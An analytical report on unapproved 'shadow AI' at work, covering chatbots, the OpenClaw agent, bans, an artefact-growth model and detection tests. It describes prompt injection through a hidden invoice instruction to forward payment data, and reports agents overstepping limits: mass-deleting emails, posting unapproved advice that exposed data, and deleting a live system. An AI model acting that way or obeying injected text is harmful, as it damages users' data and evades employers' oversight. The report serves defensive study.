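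Anyone who studied shadow IT would recognize these drivers, but the remaining one is less familiar. Several interviewees said their executives' enthusiasm for AI gave staff implicit permission to experiment before any rules existed. An employee who installed a file-sharing program in 2012 was unlikely to have heard the chief executive praise file sharing. Encouragement from executives is not among the twelve causes in the review by Klotz and colleagues.

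Most organisations combined several controls, typically providing an approved assistant (usually Copilot), training staff in handling data, and monitoring visits and uploads to other AI services. At one, software that detects sensitive data leaving the company raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. Some displayed a warning when an employee opened a public chatbot, or switched off features they considered risky. A few blocked all unapproved tools. The only product that all 27 blocked was DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot on which the Australian government had issued advice.

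Senior staff know these controls well but are poorly placed to see what escapes them. One interviewee said that employees were building their own systems to search company documents with a language model, and that management found out only when the builders wanted to share them. If management usually learns of unapproved systems this way, the interviewees' confidence that nobody was running unapproved agents is weak evidence. They also called the employees well-meaning, but they were judging mainly from those whom monitoring had caught or who had come forward, and a manager responsible for data security has some reason to describe an incident as harmless. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts are self-reported and may miss what happens on the front line.

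### Why people keep quiet

Some of what looks like concealment is ignorance. According to a study that Klotz and colleagues quote, 80% of employees who violated their company's IT standards did not know they were doing so. People who don't know about a rule have no reason to report breaking it, and the IT department can't tell their silence from concealment.

The surveys suggest that others know or suspect a rule exists and fear the consequences. But fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation, because people are also reluctant to disclose AI use that breaks no rule. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, cited by Canale and Soulis, about half of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. They may have worried about how others would judge the work. That worry has some basis, since experiments in the shadow IT literature found that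 people considered information less credible when it came from an unapproved system. The finance analyst might reasonably expect readers to trust her report on supplier payments less if she mentioned the chatbot.

Employees who disclose a tool also risk losing it. More than half of the systems that Fürstenau and colleagues studied did not survive discovery. At one bank in their sample, the IT department already knew about the marketing unit's customer database, but the unit withheld its requirements and blocked a change of control. The unit did not want to hand over a system that worked, and nobody there seems to have feared a reprimand.

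The right response depends on the motive. Clearer rules would help the employee who doesn't know she is breaking one, but they might make the marketing unit hide more of its AI use.

### Do bans only push use out of sight?

Many people who write about shadow AI believe that bans are useless or counterproductive. Interviewees in the Australian study compared them to banning pens or phones, and several warned that staff would move to personal devices, where, as one said, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the same argument about national policy. He expects that if governments restrict access to AI models without offering a supervised alternative, use will move to places where nobody can audit it.

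Some employees will almost certainly evade a ban on AI tools, since it is easy to photograph a screen. But there is little good evidence that enough of them will do so to make the ban useless.

The interviewees were predicting what their staff would do. Most had chosen not to impose a strict ban, so they had no results to report, and they had an interest in believing that the choice was right. Gomes points to smuggled AI chips and to the Gartner survey in which most organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited tools. The survey shows that some people get around prohibitions, but it doesn't show that prohibitions fail, because it doesn't compare those organisations with similar ones that had no prohibition.

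Canale and Soulis cite a third kind of evidence, a simulation model of policies on "bring your own AI". In the model, prohibition left an organisation with about as much risk as the baseline policy. The model helps show which assumptions would make a ban futile, but the modeller has to assume how readily employees switch to their phones, which is the point in dispute.

In their review of shadow IT, Klotz and colleagues say that prohibitions "might have limited effects". They consider a complete ban unreasonable, mainly because it would sacrifice the benefits of shadow IT and put off motivated employees. But they say strict prohibition may be better for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, which would seem to include water and energy companies.

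One organisation in the Australian study reported no shadow AI, which its representative attributed to having blocked unapproved tools comprehensively and "pretty early on in the surge of ChatGPT's popularity". This account should not be dismissed on the assumption that staff had simply moved to their phones. They did have a reason to want help, since the same interviewee mentioned databases dating from the 1980s. But if finding shadow AI and finding none both count as proof that bans fail, no observation could count in favour of a ban.

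This organisation may have been different because it imposed its ban early. At another operator, people were already using ChatGPT by the time the policies arrived, and "the inertia of that has continued". Employees lose little when a tool is banned before many of them have tried it, but two years later the same ban would take away something they regularly use for work. The early ban is still a single case, reported by someone who could not see employees' phones. To tell how much use had stopped and how much had moved, researchers would need anonymous answers from employees before and after a ban, and from employees at comparable employers without one.

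Blocking chatbots can reduce their use while hiding the use that remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees use public chatbots on their work laptops. The company blocks the chatbots, and 200 of those employees give up while the other 100 carry on at home or on their phones. Use has fallen by two-thirds, but none of it appears in the company's logs any more, so there are now 100 hidden users where there were none. One would expect a partial effect like this from a rule that is inconvenient to break and hard to enforce.

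Whether such a ban is worthwhile depends on what the company did with its view of the 300 and on what type of use remains. The company has given up something valuable if it read the logs, stopped the worst uploads and talked to the people responsible, but it has lost little if nobody looked at the logs. A ban probably cuts bulk uploads, such as whole spreadsheets and document collections, more than short questions, because photographing a page and retyping the answer is tedious. The block on DeepSeek is an easier case, because employees who wanted a chatbot had plenty of others and little reason to evade the block.

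A broad ban probably reduces unapproved use, especially if it comes early, and hides most of what is left.

### What approved tools change

Most of the Australian organisations hoped that staff would use an approved tool instead of shadow AI. One interviewee warned that staff without an approved tool would find their own, and another expected a common tool to reduce shadow AI use.

Staff kept using unapproved assistants alongside approved ones, particularly when they thought the approved one lacked something. The interviews suggest that they did so because no single licence covers all the tools they used, which included ChatGPT for general work, Claude for code, Gemini for research, Canva for presentations and Google's NotebookLM for training materials. One organisation responded to people who preferred ChatGPT or Claude by showing them that Copilot could run some of the same models. That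 would remove the objection for people who cared about the model rather than the product around it.

Researchers studying shadow IT had run into the same difficulty. Klotz and colleagues' first recommendation is to close the gaps in official systems, because this would remove a major motive for using unapproved ones. Yet only 5% of the papers they reviewed discuss this remedy, and one of those, a laboratory experiment, found evidence against it. Participants found the official system equally useful whether or not they used an unapproved one. The experimenters concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop people from using others. Similarly, an employee can be content with the company's AI assistant and still use another that is better at a particular job.

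In Verizon's data, the share of users on personal accounts fell slightly but their number rose, which is consistent with approved tools having a modest effect at best. An approved assistant may even create demand for unapproved ones, by teaching employees what such tools can do and then disappointing them.

A company might still be right to buy an approved AI tool. An analyst who moves her spreadsheet from a private account to a corporate one puts it under a contract and within reach of her employer's monitoring, even if she keeps using unapproved tools for other work. The benefit does depend on her moving the sensitive work first, and the Australian study did not measure which tasks employees moved.

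### Training and penalty-free disclosure

Nearly all of the Australian organisations relied on training or awareness campaigns. Interviewees often considered these more effective than technical restrictions, though none offered a comparison to support that view. The training focused on what data employees may share and rarely covered the use of unapproved tools. One interviewee, asked about training on shadow AI, replied, "Nothing, not yet."

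Training makes sense if most people who break the rules don't know them, as the 80% figure suggests. It should do less for people who know the rules but have decided that the deadline matters more. Klotz and colleagues cite research in which greater awareness of the risks did not necessarily reduce shadow IT. A company may have both kinds of employee, so training might leave it with fewer violators, but ones who are, on average, more determined to hide what they do.

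Some writers on shadow AI recommend an amnesty, in which employees can declare the tools they use without being punished. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found this idea in the literature, along with approved substitutes and "sandbox" environments for experiments. They describe most of this advice as prescriptive and note that only a few of the underlying studies use data from real organisations. The operators they interviewed came closest to an amnesty when they responded to incidents by teaching employees rather than disciplining them. But monitoring had usually found those employees first, so these cases are little help in predicting who would come forward unprompted.

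An amnesty removes the fear of punishment, which is only one of the reasons for keeping quiet. The marketing unit at the bank would have gained nothing from it. An employee deciding whether to declare a tool will want to know whether she can keep it, and an honest employer often can't promise that. The cases of Fürstenau and colleagues offer a partial solution. In four of the eleven replacements, business and IT staff trusted each other and the creator of the old system helped build or introduce the new one. At the IT service company, the employee who had programmed the planning database came to regard its successor as his own and contributed what he knew. No employer could put that much effort into every private chatbot account, but one might do so for the few home-made tools that a whole team depends on.

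Employees who use AI harmlessly have the least to lose by declaring it under an amnesty, so the resulting list would probably make shadow AI look more harmless than it is. The list could still show an employer which tools are in demand, and that alone may justify asking employees to fill in a short form.

### What carries over from shadow IT

Employees go around approval for AI for almost the same reasons they did with shadow IT: they have work to do, the official route is slow or inadequate, and an alternative is within reach. AI has mainly made alternatives easier to reach. The people who benefit from these tools still disagree with those who are accountable for the risks.

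The remedies for shadow IT apply less well to shadow AI, because most of them assume there is a system to find. Klotz and colleagues distinguish shadow IT, which is hidden, from "business-managed IT", which a department runs openly. Discovery turns shadow IT into business-managed IT, and the organisation can then assign an owner, fix the faults or shut the system down. The 27 systems had users, interfaces and in many cases years of history, whereas a conversation with a chatbot has none of these. By the time an employer learns about the conversation, the data has left the organisation and the answer is in a report. The employer can block the website or speak to the employee, but it has no system to take over, and finding one conversation does not reveal the next one.

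Mistakes can also be harder to trace with shadow AI than with earlier shadow IT. When an unapproved database produced a wrong figure, someone could open the database and check. If the analyst's chatbot misreads a column of payments, the mistake goes into the report under her name. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worry that infrastructure operators could be unable to reconstruct for an investigator how they reached a decision, even when they have broken no rule. An organisation could also keep shadow IT out by installing nothing new, but updates to its existing software can still add AI features.

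Agents may bring back some of what made the older systems manageable, since an agent has settings, permissions and often a program on the laptop. But Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can leave behind scripts, scheduled tasks and MCP servers that nobody approved either, and some of these may run agents of their own. In the shadow IT era, a person had to build each system or sign up for it. Canale and Soulis argue, from a model rather than measurements, that the tools agents leave behind could multiply faster than an IT department retires them.

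## What changes when the unapproved tool is an agent

A chatbot works only with what an employee types or pastes into it, and the conversation usually ends when she closes the tab. An agent on her laptop can find material itself and act on it, and may still be running after she goes home.

### What an agent on a work laptop inherits

Suppose the finance analyst installs OpenClaw, a free agent that spread very quickly in early 2026, and asks it to compile her monthly report on supplier payments. Most people install it with a single typed command, according to the *Technical Advisory* from the security software company Bitdefender. The program then runs with her privileges.

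The agent can read the payments spreadsheet and everything else she can open on the laptop and the shared drives. If she lets it use her browser, it can also act on the sites where she is already signed in. She entered her password and the code from her phone that morning, and most sites won't require them again for hours, even if the agent is using the browser.

The agent also needs credentials. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists a key for the language model and login details for the user's accounts, in addition to local files and third-party plug-ins. Balilti (2026) notes in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* that early versions of OpenClaw kept such credentials in plain text files, which any program running under the same account could read. Finally, the agent can run commands that install more software, change settings or schedule jobs to run later.

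Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) sorts all this into identity (the tokens the agent works with), execution (the tools that change things) and persistence (the ways changes outlast the task). Persistence is the easiest to overlook. OpenClaw keeps a memory of earlier work, and users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish in a public registry. A malicious instruction that gets into the memory can affect tasks the analyst sets weeks later. Microsoft advises keeping OpenClaw off ordinary workstations and trying it only on a separate machine with accounts created for the purpose. Microsoft sells a competing assistant, but Bitdefender, which doesn't, also tells companies to keep OpenClaw off their devices.

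An agent using the analyst's account has no more rights than she does. If her account can't release a payment, the agent can't either. She could restrict it further, but Bitdefender found that users regularly grant full disk access because that makes the tool work smoothly.

An analyst who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot sends company data to a vendor, but she chooses what to send. When she gives an agent a goal, the model picks the files, and unless the model is local, their contents go to whoever runs it. An agent may also overwrite the spreadsheet or send an email by mistake before she checks its work, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays in its answer until she copies it somewhere.

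Outsiders can also give the agent instructions. Language models do not reliably separate the text they should work on from the instructions they should follow, so an agent may follow a sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice, such as "forward the payment list to this address." Security researchers call this prompt injection. McKerchar, head of security at the security company Sophos, writes in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that anyone who can message the agent effectively gets its permissions. He doubts that the underlying problem has a complete solution. The same invoice could also mislead a plain chatbot, but the chatbot would only produce a bad summary.

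An agent can gain an employee's access to work systems without running on her work laptop. Balilti describes an employee who sets one up on a computer at home, connects it to the company's Slack workspace and her work email, and asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches the company's messages and sends the answer to her phone. In the employer's records, this might appear only as a new connection to her Slack account.

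### How far OpenClaw spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. Early reports call it Clawdbot or Moltbot, the names it had in turn before it was renamed OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. The program runs on the user's own computer, connects to a language model the user chooses, and takes instructions through messaging apps. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation took over the project.

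People usually cite OpenClaw's stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, as evidence of its popularity. The count rose from over 60,000 in late January to over 360,000 in May, which made OpenClaw the sixth most-starred project on the site. But a star is only a bookmark, so the count doesn't measure how many people use the tool. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of classifying agents, contrasts stars with use in companies: Dify, a tool for building AI applications, had about 130,000 stars and served 280 enterprises, while OpenClaw's weak security made it unsuitable for most such customers. Weak security is a good reason for companies not to approve OpenClaw, but it doesn't stop their employees from installing it.

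Better evidence would come from counting installations, and several security companies have tried. Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched the internet during an interview with VentureBeat in March and found almost 500,000 reachable copies of OpenClaw, up from 230,000 a week earlier. *Agentic Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a report of more than 135,000 copies with exposed control panels. Such scans can't distinguish a company laptop from a hobbyist's rented server, and they miss copies shielded by a firewall, as those on most office networks would be. *ASTELD* gives over 500,000 both for copies running and for copies reachable from the internet. One of these figures is probably wrong, because together they imply that almost no copies were shielded.

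The most quoted figure for use inside companies is Balilti's. His employer, Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents' access, found that employees at 22% of its customers were using the program. Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, reported the finding on 29 January, so it describes the first weeks of the craze. The 22% is a share of organisations, though readers could take the title of Balilti's article, "One in Five Have it Installed", to mean one in five people.

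A rough calculation shows how few users that could take. If every customer had 1,000 employees, each equally likely to use the program regardless of what colleagues did, about one user in every 4,000 employees would be enough for 22% of customers to have at least one. Real users cluster because colleagues recommend tools to each other, so the true share could well have been several times higher, though still tiny.

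Two other vendors found copies on company machines at about the same time. *OpenClaw* (Yahalom, 2026) reports that Yahalom's company, Astrix, alerted customers whose employees had installed the agent on work devices, often with settings that could have let attackers reach systems such as Salesforce and GitHub. Bitdefender's records from business customers showed employees installing "hundreds of AI agents", but Bitdefender doesn't say how many machines it monitors, so these could be a very small fraction of the total. All three companies profit from alarm about unapproved agents, and none published enough data to calculate the share of employees using them. But all three had direct access to the records, and they agree that the software was on corporate machines within weeks of becoming famous.

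### Who restricted it, and with what effect

Some of the first known bans came from South Korean technology companies. In February, Seo (2026) reported in *AI Freely Controls Computers* that Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told staff not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao confirmed that its notice covered the internal network and work devices. The company did not object to the agent itself. Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open-source AI OpenClaw* describes how developers can connect it to Kakao's own platform for MCP servers.

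China went further in March, when government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The Star's version of the report (2026) adds that some employees could not install it on personal phones that used the company's network either. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the authorities also published security guidelines and that the central bank issued its own warning. Singapore chose to advise rather than prohibit, and its IMDA, which regulates the digital and media sectors, published a case study on how to experiment with OpenClaw safely, for instance by giving it as little access as possible.

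Under the Chinese notices, several organisations had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. Like an amnesty, this relies on employees being willing to report a tool they could then lose.

Nobody seems to have published counts of OpenClaw on the affected machines before and after a ban, so the effect of bans is unknown. Asia Business Daily reported that overall use was rising in Korea while bans spread, but use may not have risen at the companies with bans. Security experts disagree about whether blocking will work. McKerchar thinks most organisations with reasonably mature controls should be able to block the program, though he would also offer staff alternatives. Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, told Muncaster that blocking is "not a scalable strategy" because people will find ways around it.

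McKerchar is probably right about company laptops. A public chatbot is a website, but OpenClaw has to be installed, and many employers already control what their laptops can run. Barr's objection is stronger when the agent runs on a home computer, as in Balilti's example, or when the employee switches to a rival that the ban doesn't name.

By late March, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* already listed rival products from Nvidia, Anthropic, Perplexity and Snowflake. Their makers presented most of them as safer for businesses. Axios attributes these products to excitement about OpenClaw rather than to the bans. Employers now have alternatives they can approve, but employees also have more agents to choose from, and not every employer will approve the same one.

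### Twenty-nine per cent, half, or none

Published figures for unapproved agents of all kinds, not just OpenClaw, differ so widely that some seem at first to be wrong.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* stated that 29% of employees had used unapproved agents for work tasks. The headline of a Microsoft press release gave the figure as "nearly one in three employees". A footnote in the first text attributes it to a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, which a research firm conducted for Microsoft in July and August 2025. The respondents were people whose job is to protect companies' data, rather than a cross-section of employees, and they were surveyed months before OpenClaw was released.

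Neither announcement gives the wording of the question, so it is unclear what the 29% measures. Respondents may have estimated the share of their colleagues who use unapproved agents, which would make the figure an average of guesses about behaviour hidden from them. Or 29% of respondents may have said that employees at their organisation had used such agents, which would be true if even one employee had. They may also have been describing their own use. It is also unclear what respondents understood by "agent". In the same announcement, Microsoft counts as an "active agent" anything built with two of its tools that has dealt with at least one user in 28 days, which could include a simple assistant that answers questions about holiday leave.

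As a share of all employees, 29% is hard to believe for the summer of 2025. The better surveys suggest that about a third of employees at large companies use unapproved AI of any kind, and nearly all of that seems to be chatbots.

The second figure comes from Snyk, a company that sells security tools to software developers. Canale and Soulis cite its scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding programs. Snyk has the advantage of having scanned machines rather than surveyed people. But it looked only at developers, who adopted agents before anyone else, and finding an MCP server does not prove that it was unapproved. Snyk found that some of these servers were missing from the companies' central inventories, but they may have been approved but never recorded.

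Cyberhaven's *Agentic AI Adoption Surges* (2026) has the same limitation. The share of developers at the data security company's customers who used AI programs that run on their own machines and can act for them peaked at 60.5% in May 2026, about double the share a year earlier. That share includes programs their employers bought. Cyberhaven's headline, that use of Claude Desktop grew by 1,233% in the first half of 2026, exaggerates the trend because Claude Desktop started from a small base and its two main rivals lost users. Use of the three programs together grew by 43%.

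By contrast, senior staff at Australian infrastructure operators reported no unapproved agents when Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed them. One described the use of AI as "very casual shadow AI", and another said "It's just chat". These staff were poorly placed to notice agents, but some of the operators may really have had no unapproved ones at the time, since water and energy companies probably employ fewer developers than the workplaces of most of Snyk's subjects.

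A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 40 of them developers, shows how all three results can be accurate. A scan finds MCP servers on half of the developers' machines, as in Snyk's data. The company has approved the agents that 12 of those 20 developers use, but the other eight, or 0.8% of the workforce, run unapproved agents. The head of data security can correctly tell a survey that employees have turned to unapproved agents, while a senior manager in operations can honestly report that she has only come across chat.

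Unapproved agents were therefore rare in early 2026, at least outside software teams. At a typical large company, perhaps a low single-digit percentage of all employees used one, though this is a judgement based on the evidence rather than a measurement. The share has very likely risen since. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, is easier to install, and Canale and Soulis report that general-purpose desktop agents are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers.

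### Could the tools that agents leave behind multiply?

The number of people who run agents may understate the problem, because agents can leave software and scheduled tasks behind. The analyst's agent might write a script that downloads bank statements, schedule it to run every Monday and set up an MCP server for the payments database. All three can stay on the laptop after she stops using the agent. Canale and Soulis call these artefacts. Some are "agentic", meaning they call a language model themselves and can create further artefacts without anyone asking.

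Their model tracks the stock of unapproved artefacts from one month to the next:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ) Xₜ + ρAₜ

- Xₜ is the number of unapproved artefacts in the organisation in month t.
- Aₜ is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent in that month.
- ρ (rho) is the number of artefacts that each of these employees creates per month with the agent's help.
- δ (delta) is the share of the stock that goes out of use each month, either because the organisation finds and retires it or because people abandon it.
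- φ (phi) is the share of the stock that is agentic.
- σ (sigma) is the number of new artefacts that each agentic artefact creates per month with no person involved.

Suppose a company has 1,000 artefacts, a tenth of them are agentic (φ = 0.1), and each of those creates one new artefact a month (σ = 1). The agentic artefacts then add 10% to the stock (σφ = 0.10), or 100 artefacts, in the first month. If the company retires 5% of the stock that month (δ = 0.05), it loses 50 and ends with 1,050, before counting anything that employees create with their agents. If it retires 15%, it loses 150 and ends with 950. The stock grows without limit if σφ is larger than δ, and eventually stops growing if δ is larger.

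Canale and Soulis illustrate this with σφ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5 (one new artefact every two months for each agent user). The table applies these values to a company where, for simplicity, every employee uses an unapproved agent from the first month and nobody has any artefacts at the start.

| Artefacts per employee after | 5% retired each month (δ = 0.05) | 15% retired each month (δ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
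| 1 year | 8 | 5 |
| 2 years | 22 | 7 |
| 5 years | 177 | 9.5 |
| In the long run | No limit; growth approaches 5% a month | 10 |

Gains and losses balance at 10, the figure in the last row. Each employee adds half an artefact a month, and the existing stock shrinks by a net 5% a month (15% retired minus 10% reproduced), which is also half an artefact when the stock is 10.

Nobody has measured σ. The nearest evidence that Canale and Soulis cite is a study of 177,000 MCP tools, in which the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% in little more than a year. Agents are acting more, but the study does not show that what they leave behind creates anything further. To measure σ, an employer would have to trace every new script and scheduled task to its origin and find out whether a person had asked for it. Canale and Soulis say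 that their values are illustrative and that they don't claim any organisation is above the threshold.

The model also leaves out factors that would slow growth in practice. Agentic artefacts use paid computing time, a company has only so many tasks worth automating, and an employee with 177 automations would presumably notice some of them. Nor does a growing stock necessarily mean growing risk, because the model counts a script that renames photographs the same as an agent that can reach the payments database.

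The half of the argument that doesn't depend on artefacts reproducing is more convincing. If σ is zero, so that nothing reproduces, and the company retires 5% of artefacts a month, the stock still settles at 10 per employee. In the version of the model for ordinary shadow IT, where employees only sign up for tools or install them, it settles at one. The tenfold difference comes entirely from ρ, the assumption that agents make new tools much easier to build. Canale and Soulis cite some evidence for this, a McKinsey survey in which nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a software product because coding agents could build it in-house. They also cite a randomised trial in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower, but the trial concerned mature software, and an analyst who wants a small script for herself doesn't need to match a professional.

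An IT department worried about this could start before anyone measures σ, by counting the scripts, scheduled tasks and MCP servers on a sample of laptops and repeating the count a few months later.

### What has gone wrong so far

The most serious documented incident with an apparently unapproved agent involved a British CEO. On 22 February 2026, someone using the name "fluffyduck" offered access to the CEO's computer for $25,000 on a forum for stolen data. According to VentureBeat, the main attraction was the CEO's OpenClaw assistant. The buyer would get all the CEO's conversations with it, the company's production database, keys to a share-trading account, and what the CEO had told the assistant about family and finances. OpenClaw had stored all this in unencrypted text files, so the thief did not have to search for it.

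The account relies on the seller's listing, which a researcher at Cato Networks documented, and sellers of stolen data have reason to exaggerate. VentureBeat treats the agent as unapproved, although it is hard to say what approval means when the user runs the company. It is unclear whether anyone bought the access or how the attacker got in. The agent may have played no part in the break-in and only made it more valuable.

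OpenClaw also mass-deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, as Palazzolo recounts in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The incident would count as shadow AI only if she was using the agent for work without Meta's approval. Astrix found dangerous settings on its customers' machines, but Yahalom describes only what attackers could have done with them.

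Approved agents have caused trouble too, and here the evidence is firmer. In March 2026, Meta confirmed to Axios that one of its in-house agents had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff unauthorized access to sensitive company and customer data, according to The Information. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data. At Amazon's cloud business, AWS, a person set an agent's permissions wrongly, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report cited by Axios.

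These few cases can't show whether approved or unapproved agents are more dangerous. Large companies run many approved agents, and journalists ask about them. If the analyst's unapproved agent deletes a folder, the company's records will probably show that she deleted it, and she has little reason to correct them.

But Meta and Amazon knew about their agents, and a perfect inventory entry for each would not have prevented either incident. Amazon's agent had permissions it should not have had. At Meta, the agent's advice took effect only because a person trusted it and acted on it. So an employer that finds every unapproved agent and approves it without changing what it can do has gained less than it may think.

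Knowing about the agent was more useful after the incident. Meta could identify the agent that had posted the advice and look into who had opened the data. When the British company's security team discovered the breach, it could not tell how many other copies of OpenClaw were running in the organisation and had no central way to switch them off.

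## How well unapproved agents can be detected

A company that wants to know how many copies of OpenClaw its employees are running can check its network traffic, software inventory, account and billing records, or the laptops themselves. All of these can reveal a well-known product, but an agent that an employee wrote herself may leave almost no trace in any of them.

### Where a company can look

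Many companies send web traffic through a filter that checks each address against a catalogue of known services. A security team at the State University of New York can use such a filter to look up how many people used each AI service, how much data they uploaded and downloaded, and which users and devices transferred the most (Kench, 2026, *Discovering AI Usage with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management*).

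The catalogue limits what a filter can find. Microsoft's has more than 31,000 applications, but according to Microsoft's documentation, which Canale and Soulis quote, its filter "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog". A filter also can't separate approved from unapproved use of the same service. If the company has bought access to Claude for its developers and the finance analyst's own agent also uses Claude, traffic from both goes to the same place.

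Network records have worked in practice for simpler cases. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 87 nurses at a Romanian hospital had transferred patient data to unapproved AI tools over three months. The study relied partly on the hospital's logs of uploads and of visits to AI sites from its workstations. The hospital's monitoring caught some transfers, but the researchers describe a clean record only as "no detected transfer" because the logs don't cover personal devices or other networks.

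A software inventory lists the programs installed on each laptop. When Kench filtered one for AI, it returned Microsoft 365 Copilot, Ollama, which runs models locally, and the design and video editors Canva and CapCut. The editors have AI features, but finding them on a laptop is little evidence that anyone uses those features and no evidence that anyone runs agents. A home-made agent would not appear at all, since a script of a few dozen lines has no installer.

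Account and billing records are easier to check. In *Shadow AI*, Sreedharan (2026), who heads a small security consultancy, suggests starting with sign-ups under company email addresses, expense claims and card statements. An analyst who uses her private address and pays for the tool herself appears in none of these. If the agent runs on her home computer, account records may still show its connection to the company's Slack or email. Sreedharan also recommends asking team leads, who may mention tools that don't appear in any log.

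The laptop holds the most evidence of an agent. Canale and Soulis sort this evidence into six kinds: program names and signatures, running processes, network connections, installation records, settings, and traces of past use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left all six on the laptop they examined. A short Python script they wrote to imitate an agent left only two, a connection to a model service and a shell (a program that runs commands for other programs).

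### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis argue that agents can't be caught by flagging every program that keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, as an agent does, because a lot of ordinary software does both too. Looking for behavior is an obvious way to catch an agent that has no product name, and security software has long caught unknown malware this way.

Suppose the analyst's laptop runs two scripts. One contacts a language model every five seconds and passes a command to a shell after each reply. The other does exactly the same with a service that publishes exchange rates. They start the same processes, connect at the same times and exchange the same amounts of data. Canale and Soulis call such programs behavioural twins, and describe any running program p by two sets of observations:

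- β(p) (beta) is its behaviour, which includes the processes it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections.
- ι(p) (iota) is its identity, meaning any text that names the program or the services it contacts, such as a product name or a web address.

Programs a and b are twins if β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Now take a detector f that uses only behaviour, so that its verdict on p is f(β(p)). Since a and b give it the same input, it must give the same output:

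f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

If program a is an agent and program b is not, the detector either misses a or wrongly flags b. Better tuning can't help, because the detector never receives the information that distinguishes the two.

Canale and Soulis call the statement trivial, and it applies only to exact twins. Real agents may differ from automation in timing and volume, which count as behaviour. For example, a language model typically sends its answer in small pieces as it produces them, which gives the traffic a timing pattern not found when a table of exchange rates is sent.

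*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that the timing and volume of encrypted traffic alone were enough to tell different agent activities apart. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues calculated 176 statistics from encrypted traffic without reading its contents. According to Canale and Soulis, they could identify which model had answered with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Both papers treat this as a threat to users' privacy, but an employer could in principle use the same signals to detect unapproved agents.

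This method is still far from a usable detector. Pouryousef and colleagues kept the prompt fixed while they compared models, but employees' prompts vary widely. They also distinguished language models from each other, whereas a detector would have to distinguish a language model from other software, such as a backup program. The method gives a probability and does not identify the program or the person. It can also reveal more than an employer looking for unapproved software needs to know. In another study that Canale and Soulis cite, researchers inferred the topic of 53% of an assistant's encrypted responses.

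Canale and Soulis's program, Agent Detector, instead checks whether a process is connected to a known model service and whether it also runs commands. The exchange-rate script isn't connected to such a service. An ordinary chat program is, but it doesn't run commands.

This solution again depends on a catalogue. Agent Detector's catalogue lists 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services, and it is hard to keep current. An earlier version lacked some of the addresses that Anthropic publishes for its own service. The November 2026 version still has no entry for OpenClaw, the best-known unapproved agent of the year, so Agent Detector would have to find it through its general rules.

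### A test with 24 programs on one laptop

Canale and Soulis tested the idea on the first author's Windows laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents. Each kept contacting a model service or a stand-in for one, and all but one also sent harmless commands to a shell. Those that contacted real services used invalid keys, so no model answered. Three more programs were AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server running alone.

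The other nine programs were harmless. Three were exact twins of agents, five were routine developer tasks such as downloading and building software, and one was included to trigger a known mistake in Agent Detector. The researchers ran each program five times and counted its majority outcome.

The researchers compared Agent Detector with a search for known program names and with two behavioural rules. One rule flagged any program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other, narrower rule applied the same test only to programs that run scripts, such as Python. In the table, precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the method flagged. Both measures exclude the AI components.

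| Method | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Behavioural rule, script-running programs only | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected from the argument. They also flagged a standard command that developers use to install packages. Elsewhere on the laptop, the broader rule flagged a real coding agent, but also a code editor and Windows Explorer.

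These rules would do much worse in an office, where harmless programs vastly outnumber agents. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 programs are agents and that the narrower rule performs as it did in the test, excluding the twins. It would find seven or eight of the agents but also flag one in six harmless programs, producing 165 false alarms. Precision would fall to about 4%. The one-in-six rate comes from only six harmless programs, so the true rate could be very different, but even a much lower rate would produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

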